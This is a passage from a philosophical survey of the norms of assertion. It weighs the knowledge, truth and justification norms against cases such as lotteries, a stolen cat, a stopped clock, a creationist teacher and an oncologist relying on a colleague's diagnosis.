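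Benton (2011) gives a related argument in *Two More for the Knowledge Account of Assertion*. "She's gone, I think" is a normal thing to say, but "She's gone, I know" sounds redundant, as we would expect if the flat statement already presents the speaker as knowing. But Mandelkern and Dorst accept "The war started in 1760, that I know", which is natural when the speaker wants to separate what they know from what they don't.

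This pattern seems to favour the view that assertions convey knowledge over the view that they convey sureness. "She's gone, I'm sure" isn't redundant, and if anything it sounds weaker than "She's gone", as though the speaker had worked it out rather than seen her leave. If flat assertions mainly conveyed that the speaker was sure, adding "I'm sure" should be as redundant as adding "I know".

### Reasoning from a disjunction

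Benton also revives an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Adler. In the example, two people are discussing a murder. One says that either Miss Scarlett did it or the weapon was a wrench, and the other replies that the wrench is too heavy for Miss Scarlett. Both treat the reply as a useful addition that lets them conclude that exactly one of the two possibilities is right.

If the first speaker were only reporting a high probability, the reply should count against the claim, because it rules out one of the ways in which the claim could be true. Let F be "Miss Scarlett did it" and W "the weapon was a wrench". Suppose the chance of F alone is 40%, of W alone 30%, of both 20% and of neither 10%. Then F ∨ W starts at 90%. Once the reply rules out both together, it falls to

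(0.4 + 0.3) / (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.875.

The probability always falls like this unless it started at 100% or there was no chance of both. Adler's explanation is that the two people treat the disjunction as something the first speaker knows, so they can build on it without recalculating its probability.

With other numbers the drop is much larger. If the chance of both is 60%, of each alone 5% and of neither 30%, the disjunction falls from 70% to 25%. Someone who said "Scarlett or the wrench" only because they suspected Scarlett *with* the wrench would be in this situation, and they ought to retract. The listener in Adler's case evidently assumes that the speaker has better grounds than that. This is a problem for the view that assertions merely report high probabilities. It is less of a problem for a norm of justified belief, since people also reason from their settled beliefs without recalculating,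 whether or not those beliefs are knowledge.

### An unspoken "I know"

Most of these patterns support the representation thesis, that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it. Van Elswyk's *Representing knowledge* explains the thesis through grammar. It proposes that ordinary declarative sentences contain an unpronounced "I know", so "Whales are mammals" has the same structure as "Whales are mammals, I know".

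As Graham sets out the view, the sentence has two layers of meaning. It is true if whales are mammals, and appropriate to use if the speaker knows that they are. The unspoken "I know" affects only the second layer. Saying "I know" aloud is redundant because it is already there, and a Moorean sentence clashes because its second half contradicts the unspoken part of its first half. Some languages offer a precedent, since their grammar requires speakers to mark how they know what they are saying.

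Graham uses this theory against Benton without defending it. Benton argues first that the conversational patterns support the representation thesis, and then that the knowledge norm best explains that thesis. If grammar explains it equally well, the second step fails, and people could accept all the evidence so far but still deny that assertion requires knowledge. Graham concludes that only direct evidence about which assertions people permit can settle the matter.

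Graham's argument shows that we can't tell from challenges and hedges alone *why* people shouldn't assert what they don't know. The reason could be a special rule for assertion or, as Pagin suggests, the general rule against misleading people. The argument doesn't show that such assertions are permissible, because on the grammatical theory, speakers who lacked knowledge would still be misrepresenting themselves.

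Mandelkern and Dorst use a game show example to object to the grammatical theory. The host asks when the Seven Years' War started, and the contestant admits to knowing only the century. When the host insists on a guess, the contestant says, "The war started in 1760." That sounds fine to Mandelkern and Dorst, but "I know that the war started in 1760" would be absurd, which is hard to explain if the two sentences convey the same thing. Van Elswyk could say that guesses leave out the unspoken words. The theory would then need a rule for when speakers leave them out, which would be hard to test because nobody hears the words either way.

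### Is assertion weak?

The game show example is part of a wider argument that assertion doesn't require anything like knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst hold that people can properly assert things they aren't sure of, don't know, and even consider less likely than not. In their view, assertion requires belief, but only in the weak sense in which someone can believe a horse will win without being at all sure.

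In their main example, John is bringing a takeaway to dinner. Liam thinks there is a 55% chance of Indian food, 25% of Chinese, 15% of Thai and 5% of Italian. When Mark asks what John will bring, Liam gives an unremarkable answer, "He'll bring Indian. That's his favourite, after all." In another example, 98 people have accepted invitations to a gala, and each has a 99% chance of coming. If the chances are independent, the probability that they all come is 0.99⁹⁸, or about 37%, but an organiser can still say that there will be 98 guests. The gala is a weaker example because nobody would complain if 97 turned up, so "98" may only be an approximation.

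Other conversational patterns also seem to fit this view. People often ask for assertions with "What do you think?", as when Latif asks what Marta thinks will happen in an election and she says, "Joe will win." After hearing Liam's answer, Mark can report that Liam thinks John will bring Indian, but not that Liam is certain of it. "Do you know that?" and "Are you sure?" are ordinary responses to Liam, but "Do you think that?" is very strange. Mandelkern and Dorst argue that this is because Liam's assertion already commits him to believing what he says, whereas the first two questions ask for something new.

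Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply to each of these points. A question can invite a weak answer without ruling out a stronger one, so Marta may be offering more than Latif asked for. Mark's report is true even if Liam claimed to know, since people normally think what they know. Journalists write that experts "think" something without implying that the experts don't know it. The strangeness of "Do you think that?" shows that assertion requires at least belief, which defenders of the knowledge norm accept. They can add that "You don't know that!" would hardly be so aggressive if assertion required only belief.

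They also deny that the contestant, and perhaps Liam, is making an assertion, because guessing and predicting are different acts with laxer standards. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that this makes the knowledge norm true by definition unless its defenders can separate assertions from guesses without mentioning norms. One possible test is whether the speaker offers the claim for others to believe on the speaker's word. The contestant clearly doesn't, since everyone has just heard the contestant admit ignorance. Liam's case is less clear. If Mark bought beer to go with a curry and John arrived with pizza, Mark could reasonably complain that Liam should have said he was guessing.

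Moorean sentences are also a problem for a weak norm. If Liam may say that John will bring Indian and that he doesn't know it, he should be able to say both in one sentence. Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively propose a separate rule, that people asserting p should *act as if* they are absolutely certain of p. The rule applies only at the moment of speaking, so the contestant can admit ignorance before and after. They compare asserting to giving orders, where "Close the door! I don't know if you will" sounds wrong even though a speaker can give an order without knowing that it will be obeyed. They admit they can't explain why there would be such a rule.

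Hedging is harder for Mandelkern and Dorst to explain. If a 55% chance is enough for Liam to say "He'll bring Indian", it is unclear what he gains by adding "I think". They answer that "I think" suggests that the speaker doesn't know, because otherwise the speaker would have said "I know". But a speaker who makes a flat statement could also have said "I know", and the flat statement doesn't suggest ignorance. They reply that, on standard linguistic theories, listeners don't compare a flat statement with the longer one that begins "I know". The knowledge norm offers a simpler explanation, because on that view a flat statement already presents the speaker as knowing. The examples show that people often make flat statements on weak grounds without annoying anyone, but they don't show that flat and hedged statements have the same standard.

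### Does belief require knowledge too?

Hedging is also awkward for philosophers who think that people should *believe* only what they know. Nes, in *Assertion, Belief, and 'I believe'-Guarded Affirmation*, raises the problem with a passer-by who tells someone looking for the station, "I believe it's the first street on your left." van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle, in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, turn the problem into an argument against the knowledge norm of belief:

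1. A flat assertion that the station is on the left commits the speaker to knowing it.
2. "I believe it's on the left" commits the speaker to believing it.
3. If people must believe only what they know, it also commits the speaker to knowing it.
4. The hedged answer would then be no weaker than the flat one.
5. But it is weaker, so belief doesn't require knowledge.

Nes considers several solutions and thinks the best is to treat hedges such as "I believe" as only approximately correct, like saying "three o'clock" at two minutes past. The comparison is imperfect, because people who say "I believe" are much less aware that they are approximating.

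Lauffer (2024), in *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, takes "I believe" literally and rejects step 4. On this view, there are many ways of knowing, as there are many shades of blue, and they differ in their source and in how probable they make the claim. Any of them is enough for belief, but a flat assertion often requires a particular one. For example, a patient expects a doctor to have read the test results, not just heard about them from an assistant. Similarly, the person giving directions may know where the station is, but not in the way the traveller is entitled to expect, and "I believe" signals this.

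This could explain why people add "but I don't know". Lauffer holds that "know" normally picks out whatever kind of knowledge the conversation calls for, so the speaker may be denying only that kind. The explanation is much less convincing when the evidence is weak. Suppose three horses have a 45%, 28% and 27% chance of winning. It seems fine to say "I believe the first horse will win", even though it will probably lose. Lauffer is reluctant to say that the speaker knows it will win, and suggests instead that the belief breaks the norm understandably, because people compare the favourite with each rival separately and forget that the rivals together are more likely to win. In support, Lauffer notes that "This horse will probably lose, but I believe it will win" sounds odd.

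That may be right about some gamblers, but others know the odds and still say which horse they believe will win. Everyday belief is probably too weak to require knowledge, which makes it harder to derive the knowledge norm of assertion from a similar norm for belief. This doesn't affect Goodman and Holguín's proposal that people should be *sure* only of what they know, since someone who hedges with "I believe" isn't claiming to be sure.

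## Reasonable assertions without knowledge

Liam's claim about the Indian food had only a 55% chance of being true, but flat assertions can also seem improper when they are almost certainly true. Suppose the organisers of a fair lottery have sold a million tickets and drawn one winner, but haven't announced the result. A man tells his neighbour, "Your ticket lost." The probability that he is right is 0.999999, yet the neighbour could fairly object that he doesn't know the ticket lost.

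In *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996), DeRose finds it improper to say of a ticket "It's a loser" even in a lottery with 20 million tickets, although "It's probably a loser" and "It's quite certain that it's a loser" are both fine. Someone who had read the winning number in a newspaper could say flatly that the ticket lost, even though newspapers probably misprint numbers more than once in a million times. So the risk of being wrong can't fully explain why the lottery assertion is improper.

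### Why long odds are not enough

Perhaps people may assert whatever is probable enough, and the man's odds fall just short. But no threshold below 1 would work. Let t be the proposed threshold. In a fair lottery with n tickets and one winner, the probability that any particular ticket lost is 1 − 1/n, which reaches t as soon as

n ≥ 1/(1 − t).

A million tickets are enough if t is 0.999999, and a hundred million if t is 0.99999999. In either lottery, a speaker could say of each ticket in turn that it lost. Each assertion would reach the threshold, but their conjunction would be false because one ticket won.

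A supporter of thresholds might answer that people can be entitled to assert each of many things without being entitled to assert them all at once. The author of a long history book expects to have made a mistake somewhere, and may still assert each sentence in it. But the author has at least a chance of getting everything right, whereas the speaker with the tickets can see in advance that at least one of the assertions will be false.

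Williamson's explanation is that the man breaks the knowledge norm because he doesn't know that the ticket lost, however many tickets there are. This assumes that nobody can know this from the odds alone, which most philosophers accept.

Williamson also uses the lottery against the truth norm. As Whiting explains in *Stick to the Facts*, the argument starts from a general principle about responsibility: if people must do something only under a certain condition, they must do it only when they have evidence that the condition holds. For example, since nobody should bury the living, nobody should bury a person without evidence that the person is dead. Likewise, the truth norm would imply a further rule against asserting anything without evidence that it is true. But the man has excellent evidence that the ticket lost, so he could say so without breaking this rule.

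Not everyone shares the intuition about lotteries. Benton gives lottery cases less weight than the other evidence because even some defenders of the knowledge norm, such as Turri, don't find the assertions clearly improper. Lackey, and Christopher Hill with Joshua Schechter, describe cases in which such assertions seem fine. In one, a woman convinced that her ticket has won announces that she is quitting her job, and a friend says, "Don't be crazy: your ticket didn't win." Whiting replies that she could still answer "You don't know that!", and that the stakes for her may justify breaking the norm. It is also unclear that the friend's remark is a case of proper assertion without knowledge, since someone willing to say "Your ticket didn't win" here might be just as willing to say "You know perfectly well that it didn't win."

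### The rational credibility norm

Douven thinks a version of the justification norm can explain the lottery too. Under his rational credibility norm, people should assert only what they can rationally believe. The argument about thresholds applies to belief as well as assertion, since a person who believed of each ticket that it lost would have beliefs that can't all be true. Many philosophers conclude that it isn't rational to believe outright that a particular ticket lost, only that it very probably did. If so, the man breaks Douven's norm as well as Williamson's.

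Douven then argues that his norm is simpler, because it follows from things people already accept. Simion, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Do something only if it is rational for you to do it. (Douven calls this the "zeroth law of rationality".)
2. So assert p only if it is rational for you to assert p.
3. Believing p is asserting p to oneself.
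4. If it is rational to assert p, it is rational to assert p to oneself.
5. So assert p only if it is rational for you to believe p.

Simion points out that line 5 leaves open what makes a belief rational. Douven and Lackey, like Kvanvig, take this to be justification strong enough for knowledge, while Williamson holds that it is rational to believe only what one knows. Line 5 and Williamson's view together imply the knowledge norm, so the argument doesn't favor Douven's norm until he defends his view of rational belief. I think this reply puts the two norms on an equal footing but doesn't favor the knowledge norm, because Williamson's view of rational belief is at least as controversial as Douven's. Few people would call it irrational to believe a clock that has always been right, even when the belief falls short of knowledge.

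Simion also reports a different objection, from Kelp. Suppose someone offers a person a million true beliefs in return for asserting that two plus two equals five. Douven takes the relevant goal of rationality to be having many beliefs, most of them true. Asserting the falsehood would serve that goal very well, so it would be rational to assert it but not to believe it. This breaks the link between assertion and belief in lines 3 and 4. Simion notes that Douven might avoid the problem by asking which rules lead to the most true beliefs, instead of judging each assertion separately.

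Simplicity only matters if the two norms explain the evidence equally well, and Moorean sentences suggest that they don't. Douven himself later gave up the claim that these sentences sound odd only because they are rare, and argued instead that nobody can rationally believe them. Take "p, but I don't believe p", and write Pr for the person's degree of belief:

1. Suppose that someone rationally believes p ∧ ¬Bp. Then they rationally believe p, and they rationally believe ¬Bp.
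2. Rational belief requires thinking something more likely than not, so Pr(¬Bp) > ½.
3. Anyone who rationally believes p is at least as confident that they believe it as that they don't, so Pr(Bp) ≥ Pr(¬Bp) > ½.
4. Then Pr(Bp) + Pr(¬Bp) > 1, which is impossible for probabilities.

Simion replies that this shows only that Douven's norm forbids the sentence. It also forbids "Your ticket lost", which sounds improper but not absurd. An explanation of the absurdity must show that the two halves of the sentence conflict. On the knowledge norm they do, because the first half presents the speaker as knowing p. On Douven's norm, the first half would present p only as rational to believe. A man with a phobia can admit without contradiction that it is rational to believe flying is safe but that he doesn't believe it.

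### Can truth be enough?

Matthew Weiner defends the truth norm by appealing to Grice's rules of conversation. The neighbour already knows that the ticket almost certainly lost, so the man has no reason to say "Your ticket lost" unless he has inside information. By saying it, he suggests that he does, which makes the remark misleading even if it is true and satisfies the truth norm.

Whiting also supports the truth norm but rejects this explanation. Suppose the man does have inside information, because he knows someone has weighted the balls against his neighbour's number. What he suggests is then true, but he still shouldn't say flatly that the ticket lost. Speakers can also usually cancel a suggestion of this kind, but "Your ticket lost, though I don't have any inside information" sounds no better than the original remark.

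Whiting's version of the norm is that one may assert p if and only if p is true. To explain the lottery case, he distinguishes between there *being* a permission to do something and a person *having* that permission, meaning they can act on it. He thinks people can act on a fact only if they know it. Suppose Pip opens a cupboard because he earlier saw what looked like chocolate inside. What he saw was a toy, but real chocolate happens to be hidden at the back. It seems wrong to say that Pip opened the cupboard *because it contained chocolate*, since he didn't know that it did. Similarly, if the neighbour's ticket lost, there is a permission to say so, but the man can't act on it. Nobody can act on a permission to assert a Moorean sentence, because nobody can know their own Moorean sentence.

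Whiting then uses this distinction to argue against the knowledge norm. If knowledge is what permits a speaker to assert something, then the speaker must know that they know it in order to act on that permission. That seems too demanding, and people don't normally challenge each other with "Do you know that you know?"

Whether this works depends on whether people must have the permission for what they do, or whether the permission need only exist. If it need only exist, the knowledge norm doesn't require speakers to know that they know, but a lucky guess satisfies the truth norm. Maitra and Weatherson, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Action*, describe it as close to orthodoxy that someone who has merely guessed that p shouldn't say it. If speakers must have the permission, the truth norm does rule out lucky guesses, but only by requiring speakers to know what they say. Truth would then be the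 basic requirement, and the knowledge norm would follow from it. Whiting denies that people must always have the permission for what they do, so he can say that the guesser lacks something, but not that the guesser breaks a rule.

### A stolen cat, a stopped clock and a creationist teacher

In the lottery case, the knowledge norm forbids an assertion that most people find improper. Its critics look for assertions that seem proper even though the norm forbids them.

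The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an unlucky assertion, one that is false despite the speaker's excellent evidence. A woman has had a cat for several years. A friend asks whether she has any pets, and she says, "I have a cat at home." Unknown to her, thieves have just broken into her house and stolen everything, including the cat. She couldn't have foreseen this, and her answer seems to be exactly what she should have said.

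The café clock that stopped at 4.35 provides a Gettier case. If a friend asks the time when it really is 4.35, "It's 4.35" seems a perfectly good answer.

Stella, the teacher who rejects evolution, makes what Lackey calls a selfless assertion. She is a devout Christian, but she recognises that the scientific evidence against creationism is overwhelming, and she thinks a teacher has a duty to present whatever the evidence best supports. She tells her class, "Modern day Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus." She doesn't believe this, so on the usual view of knowledge she doesn't know it. Lackey thinks she has done nothing that deserves criticism.

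The table shows what each norm implies about these assertions and two others. The justification norm has a column for each of its two versions.

| Assertion | Knowledge norm | Truth norm | Justification norm, belief not required | Justification norm, belief required | Belief norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a cat at home", after the unnoticed theft | broken | broken | met | met | met |
| "It's 4.35", from the stopped clock | broken | met | met | met | met |
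| Stella's lesson on human evolution | broken | met | met | broken | broken |
| "I have no cat at home", intended as a lie after the unnoticed theft | broken | met | broken | broken | broken |
| "Your ticket lost", believed on the odds alone and true | broken | met | depends on whether the odds justify belief | depends on whether the odds justify belief | met |

The truth norm's strangest result is that the cat owner's honest answer violates it but her lie, which happens to be true, does not. The honest answer also violates the knowledge norm, but at least the lie does too.

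Only the version of the justification norm that doesn't require belief permits the assertions in all three of the critics' examples. But as we saw, this version also has trouble explaining why Stella shouldn't add "but I don't believe it".

### Breaking a rule without being to blame

Defenders of the knowledge norm usually give the excuse reply, which accepts that the cat owner did nothing to deserve criticism but denies that this shows she followed the rule. In Williamson's version, people can reasonably do something impermissible because they reasonably but mistakenly think it is permissible. Suppose a film crew has covered a street in white foam, and a man looks out of his window and says there is snow outside. He doesn't know this, because it is false. But his evidence makes it very probable that he knows, so it is reasonable for him to say it.

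DeRose draws a similar distinction between primary and secondary propriety. An assertion is primarily proper if it actually satisfies the norm, and secondarily proper if the speaker reasonably believes that it does. On the knowledge norm, the cat owner's honest answer is primarily improper but secondarily proper. If the anxious student, who knows her history but thinks she is guessing, flatly asserted her answers, they would be primarily proper but secondarily improper. Defenders of the truth norm can also use this distinction to say that the cat owner's lie would be primarily proper but secondarily improper. It still seems odd that an attempted lie could be proper in the primary sense.

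Lackey and Douven complain that philosophers invented these distinctions to protect their favourite norms. Simion, who has defended the knowledge norm with Christoph Kelp, answers that people separate wrong actions from blameworthy agents all the time. Suppose a man promises to meet his friend Ted for lunch, but his normally reliable secretary gives him the wrong time. He breaks his promise, but he isn't to blame. If he had relied on his three-year-old son for the time, he would be to blame. In the same way, the cat owner breaks the knowledge norm but isn't to blame, because she had good reason to think she knew.

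Stella can't use this excuse, because she knows she doesn't believe what she tells the class. In Simion's view, she breaks the knowledge norm because her duty as a teacher is more important. Similarly, if the man on his way to lunch stops to take an injured stranger to hospital, he breaks his promise but does the right thing overall. As evidence, Simion imagines Stella telling her mother that she believes God created humans and has no scientific evidence for it. Nobody would criticise her for that, but a teacher who said it in a biology lesson might lose her job.

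A better test is to have Stella tell her *mother* that humans evolved from Homo erectus. If her mother later discovered that Stella had never believed it, she could reasonably feel deceived. This supports Simion's view that the classroom makes the difference. Lackey could answer that there is nothing at all wrong with what Stella says in class, whereas the man owes Ted an explanation. But perhaps that is because everyone expects teachers to present the accepted science and not their own opinions, in which case it isn't clear that Stella is speaking for herself. Her example seems weaker than the cat and the clock, where the speakers are answering a friend's question.

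### Objections to the excuse reply

Lackey rejects secondary propriety. She thinks a speaker deserves criticism as a speaker whenever, and only when, they break a norm of assertion. She imagines a twin whose experiences are exactly like her own but are produced by a demon and nearly all misleading. If Lackey's assertions are reasonable, so are her twin's, and her twin deserves no criticism for them. But the broken lunch promise is a good answer to this argument, because the man clearly broke his promise and clearly deserves no blame.

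Lee (2017), in *Knowledge Is (Still) the Norm of Assertion*, defends the knowledge norm without relying on secondary propriety. Lee distinguishes criticising the act of asserting from criticising what the speaker asserted. The twin's acts may be faultless, but what she asserts is false, and she ought to retract it if she finds out. Lee regards the need to retract an assertion as a reliable sign that it broke the norm.

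But like the shopper who withdraws the claim about the red couch, the cat owner can take back what she said without admitting that she shouldn't have said it. Kvanvig objects that only such an admission would suggest she broke a norm. Lee replies that people don't have to take back a false supposition, so falsity must be a special fault in assertions. That seems right, but it supports the truth norm more than the knowledge norm. Lee accepts that people have no reason to retract a blind guess that turns out to be true. If so, the person who read the stopped clock has no reason to retract their assertion either, and by Lee's test there is no sign that they broke a norm.

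Mikkel Gerken raises a different problem for versions of the excuse reply on which speakers are excused because they reasonably believe that they *know* what they say. A small child who reads the stopped clock and announces the time may be too unsophisticated to have beliefs about their own knowledge, yet the child's answer seems as acceptable as an adult's. Schechter (2017), in *No Need for Excuses*, suggests two answers. The excuse could depend on having good evidence that one knows, whether or not one forms the belief. Alternatively, such speakers could be exempt from the full requirement, as children are from many others. Schechter finds both answers plausible, although he rejects the knowledge norm.

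Others point out that the cat owner doesn't owe her friend an apology. This is weak evidence that she broke no rule, because people don't have to apologise for every breach. Lee's example is a basketball player who breaks the three-second rule, which limits how long attackers may stay near the basket, and owes no one an apology.

Schechter's own objection is more difficult. In his example, someone asks Jones the time just after he has looked at a clock showing 2.05. It is 2.05, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Jones *ought* to say "It's 2.05," whereas an excuse would explain only why he isn't to blame for saying it. He would deserve criticism if he stayed silent for no good reason, and he ought to say it just as much as a twin whose clock is working. Schechter makes the same point about Smith, whom passers-by ask for directions on three successive days. On the second day, a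 street on the usual route is closed without Smith's knowledge. Smith doesn't know the fastest route that day, but has just as much reason to give the usual answer as on the other two.

Schechter argues that Williamson's fullest account of excuses can't explain this. It has three layers, which he illustrates with promises:

1. The primary norm is to keep one's promises.
2. The secondary norm is to be the sort of person who keeps promises.
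3. The tertiary norm is to do whatever such a person would do in the same situation.

Someone who breaks the primary norm often has an excuse if they follow the tertiary one. In Jones's case, the tertiary norm is to assert what a person who normally asserts only what they know would assert. Neither norm requires anyone to speak, but Schechter allows Williamson to add a general duty to be helpful, which would require Jones to answer. But Williamson admits that secondary and tertiary norms have less force than the primary norm. For example, failing to do what a promise-keeper would do isn't as bad as breaking a promise. So the account implies that Jones has a weaker duty to answer than his twin, though their duties seem equally strong.

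I think defenders of the knowledge norm can answer this objection. Suppose the rules allow pharmacists to hand out a strong painkiller only for a genuine prescription. Two pharmacists each see a patient in pain with a convincing prescription, but one prescription is a flawless forgery. Both pharmacists ought to hand over the painkiller, and refusing without a reason would reflect equally badly on either, yet the one who accepts the forgery breaks the rule. Their duty to help comes from the patients' apparent need, and its strength depends on what the pharmacists have reason to believe. Jones and his twin likewise have the same reason to think they can help, so it isn't surprising that they are under equal pressure to answer. Jones could therefore have broken a rule despite this pressure, though the analogy doesn't show that he did.

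Schechter also describes a case that is harder to excuse, in which Robinson believes purely out of wishful thinking that there is life on Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. When asked whether there is life beyond the Earth, Robinson says that there is life on Europa. Schechter thinks Robinson ought to say this, because his mistake is in believing it, not in reporting his belief. Few philosophers agree, and Schechter concedes that defenders of the knowledge norm could reject his intuition. If his intuition is right, the example counts equally against the justification norm, since Robinson's belief is unjustified. Schechter suspects that assertion has no special norm, only general principles such as saying what is most helpful, but he admits that anyone who holds this view still has to explain all the evidence for the knowledge norm.

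### Would a justification norm be simpler?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics think the excuse reply adds an unnecessary step. They suggest that if people speak acceptably whenever they reasonably think they know, the norm could simply require that they reasonably think so. Declan Smithies proposes a similar norm, on which one may assert p only if one has justification to believe that one is in a position to know p.

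This norm gives the intuitive verdict in nearly all the cases so far. It permits the cat owner's honest answer and the answer based on the stopped clock, because both speakers have good reason to think they know. It forbids "Your ticket lost" because the man has reason to think he is very probably right, but no reason to think he knows. It also forbids Moorean sentences, since a little reflection shows that nobody is in a position to know them. It doesn't permit what Stella says if knowledge requires belief and she can't easily change her mind, but her role as a teacher could excuse her here as well.

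Smithies's norm makes it harder to explain what is wrong with a false assertion. After the theft, the cat owner's answer seems defective in some way, even if she isn't, but it meets the norm just as well as it would if the cat were asleep on the sofa. Neri Marsili suggests that assertions *aim* at truth, so that a false one falls short of its aim without breaking a rule. That would explain the defect, but it is an addition to the norm, just as excuses are. McKinnon (2012), in *Reasonable Assertions*, avoids the addition by denying that falsity is strictly relevant to how we should evaluate an assertion.

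Other justification norms need a further account of how much support an assertion requires. Suppose a host serves a curry from the freezer and fairly clearly remembers making it for a vegan dinner. Saying "There is no cheese in this curry" seems fine if the guest merely dislikes cheese, but not if cheese could kill the guest. Gerken and McKinnon therefore let the required amount of support vary with the situation. A defender of the knowledge norm could instead say that the host should be extra careful for moral reasons, whatever the norm of assertion is.

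People can also be excused for breaking rules that have nothing to do with assertion. Nobody proposes replacing "Keep your promises" with "Do what you reasonably believe will keep your promises", even though the man with the unreliable information wouldn't have broken the second rule. Since people need the distinction between breaking a rule and being to blame anyway, applying it to assertion is a small addition.

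Some rules, however, concern only a person's evidence. A juror should convict only if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If overwhelming evidence points to an innocent defendant, a juror who convicts makes a terrible mistake but doesn't break this rule, and so needs no excuse. The crucial question is whether the cat owner is more like this juror or like the man who missed lunch with Ted. We can't tell from the fact that her assertion seems reasonable, because it would be reasonable either way. Asking people whether she broke a rule might help, although, as Benton warns, people are often reluctant to say that a blameless person has broken one.

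## Cases where knowledge seems not to be enough

Some speakers seem to know what they say and yet to speak improperly, unlike the cat owner, who seemed to speak properly without knowing. They are a problem for the sufficiency claim, which holds that knowing p puts one in a good enough epistemic position to assert p. The claim covers only epistemic matters, such as evidence, so the guest may still have to spare the pianist's feelings.

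The knowledge norm doesn't entail the sufficiency claim. As Benton explains in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, a speaker who knows p meets the norm but could still lack the certainty or the particular kind of evidence that the conversation also requires. But anyone who thinks, like Williamson, that knowledge is the *only* epistemic requirement on assertion has to accept the sufficiency claim, and DeRose accepts it too. Most critics of the knowledge norm also have reason to accept the claim, because someone who knows p will normally have whatever these critics think assertion requires, whether truth, belief or good reasons. A counterexample would therefore be a problem for nearly everyone in the debate.

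### A diagnosis from a colleague

Lackey's best-known counterexample is about an oncologist, Matilda, who orders scans for a patient called Derek. The results arrive on her day off, so Nancy reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda that he has pancreatic cancer, but not to say what the scans showed. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer.

Nancy was originally a medical student, which made some readers doubt that Matilda knew the diagnosis. Lackey later made Nancy a very competent colleague. In that version Matilda does seem to know, since people learn a great deal from reliable informants. But her knowledge is what Lackey calls isolated and second-hand, because it rests entirely on Nancy's word and she knows almost nothing else about the matter. In *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge*, Lackey argues that such knowledge doesn't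 give her the authority to assert the diagnosis. Derek can reasonably expect his oncologist to explain the diagnosis, and would rightly resent it if she couldn't.

Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion: The Quantity and Quality of Epistemic Support*, think Matilda needs to understand why Nancy made this diagnosis and not another. Understanding cancer in general wouldn't be enough, since even the world's leading oncologist couldn't explain the diagnosis without knowing anything about Derek's results. Nor would it be enough to understand why Derek developed cancer, as a friend who knew his medical history might. Carter and Gordon don't think all assertions require understanding, since people can say that a bird is yellow without being able to explain anything. But they conclude that philosophers have been wrong to ask only *how much* support an assertion needs. If three more oncologists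 told Matilda that they agreed with Nancy, she would have more support but still couldn't explain the diagnosis.

Benton replies by imagining that Nancy comes to the appointment and can answer Derek's questions. Matilda says the same thing on the same basis, but now nothing seems wrong. Her evidence hasn't changed, so it can't be what was wrong before. At most, Derek can expect that *someone* in the room will be able to explain the diagnosis.

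Lackey's supporters might say that when Nancy is present, Matilda speaks for both of them. But Matilda could also do that in Nancy's absence, by saying that she and her colleague have talked and are both sorry to have to tell Derek the news. Another possible answer is that experts must know what they assert and have good reason to think that someone present can explain it. Benton finds this too demanding. Matilda could give Derek the diagnosis, admit that she hasn't yet gone through the results herself, and offer him another appointment. Lackey thinks Derek would still be right to feel resentful. Benton thinks any remaining resentment would be moral or professional, because doctors should break bad news when the patient can find out more about it.

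Benton's reply seems to succeed against the claim that the speaker must understand, and it has made Carter less confident about the doctor case. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, go further and see nothing wrong with the original assertion. In one of their examples, a laboratory analyses straightforward blood tests and sends the haematologist only the result, because she would reach the same one from the data. She can surely tell a patient, "You are anaemic." Bird and Hills add that science depends on experts passing on work they haven't checked. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, told the public about new variants and vaccine trials, although other people had done most of the analysis.

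They also argue that Lackey's view has a paradoxical consequence:

1. Matilda may say that Nancy knows Derek has cancer. She doesn't need any oncology to say this, only Nancy's report and the hospital's statistics on how reliable Nancy is.
2. She may say that if Nancy knows Derek has cancer, then he has cancer, because knowledge is factive.
3. She may not say that Derek has cancer, although this obviously follows from the other two statements.

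Lackey could answer that the first statement tells Derek where the diagnosis came from, whereas "You have cancer" suggests that Matilda reached it herself. That is plausible, but then Matilda's fault is misleading Derek, which she could avoid by mentioning Nancy. Carter and Gordon anticipate this and reply that Matilda misleads Derek because she lacks understanding. But it doesn't follow that lacking understanding is what she did wrong. Someone who pretends to be rich also misleads people because they aren't rich, and being poor isn't what they did wrong.

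Bird and Hills suspect that people's reactions to the case depend on their healthcare system. A patient who pays a specialist may expect the specialist's own work, while a patient of a national health service may not mind which competent doctor read the scans. They leave open whether understanding is required in ethics and aesthetics. In another of Lackey's examples, someone says that the food at a restaurant is exquisite, but knows this only from a neighbour who is a connoisseur. The remark does sound wrong, and Simion, in *Assertion: Knowledge Is Enough*, explains that it suggests the speaker has eaten there and liked the food. Adding "according to my neighbour" solves the problem without giving the speaker any more understanding of the food.

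### When more is at stake

Jessica Brown's objection to the sufficiency claim is about the amount of evidence. A husband complains that his friend knew for weeks about his wife's affair and said nothing. The friend admits to having known, but says it would have been wrong to speak before being absolutely sure, because of the damage to the marriage. Brown contrasts this with telling one's boss that he is bald, which is rude however good the evidence is. Since stronger evidence would have made it all right for the friend to speak, Brown concludes that the friend's epistemic position wasn't good enough.

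Simion rejects this inference. A woman driving her carsick nephew through a city with a 50 km/h speed limit ought to drive more slowly than that, but this doesn't make her duty to him a traffic law. In the same way, a duty can concern evidence without being an epistemic duty. "Don't jump in the lake unless you know how to swim" mentions knowledge, but its purpose is to keep people alive. The friend's duty not to wreck a marriage can therefore require more evidence than the norm of assertion does. Simion also cites Aidan McGlynn's point that the friend had plenty of evidence that the wife *might* be having an affair, but it would have been wrong to tell the husband even that. This suggests that the problem was the harm and not a special standard for flat assertions.

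Simion treats the doctor case similarly. She argues that news of cancer calls for an especially reliable source, and that Matilda could properly have passed on the diagnosis if the head of the department had given it to her. Simion's argument is less convincing than Benton's reply, because even then Matilda couldn't have answered Derek's questions.

### Advice one wouldn't act on

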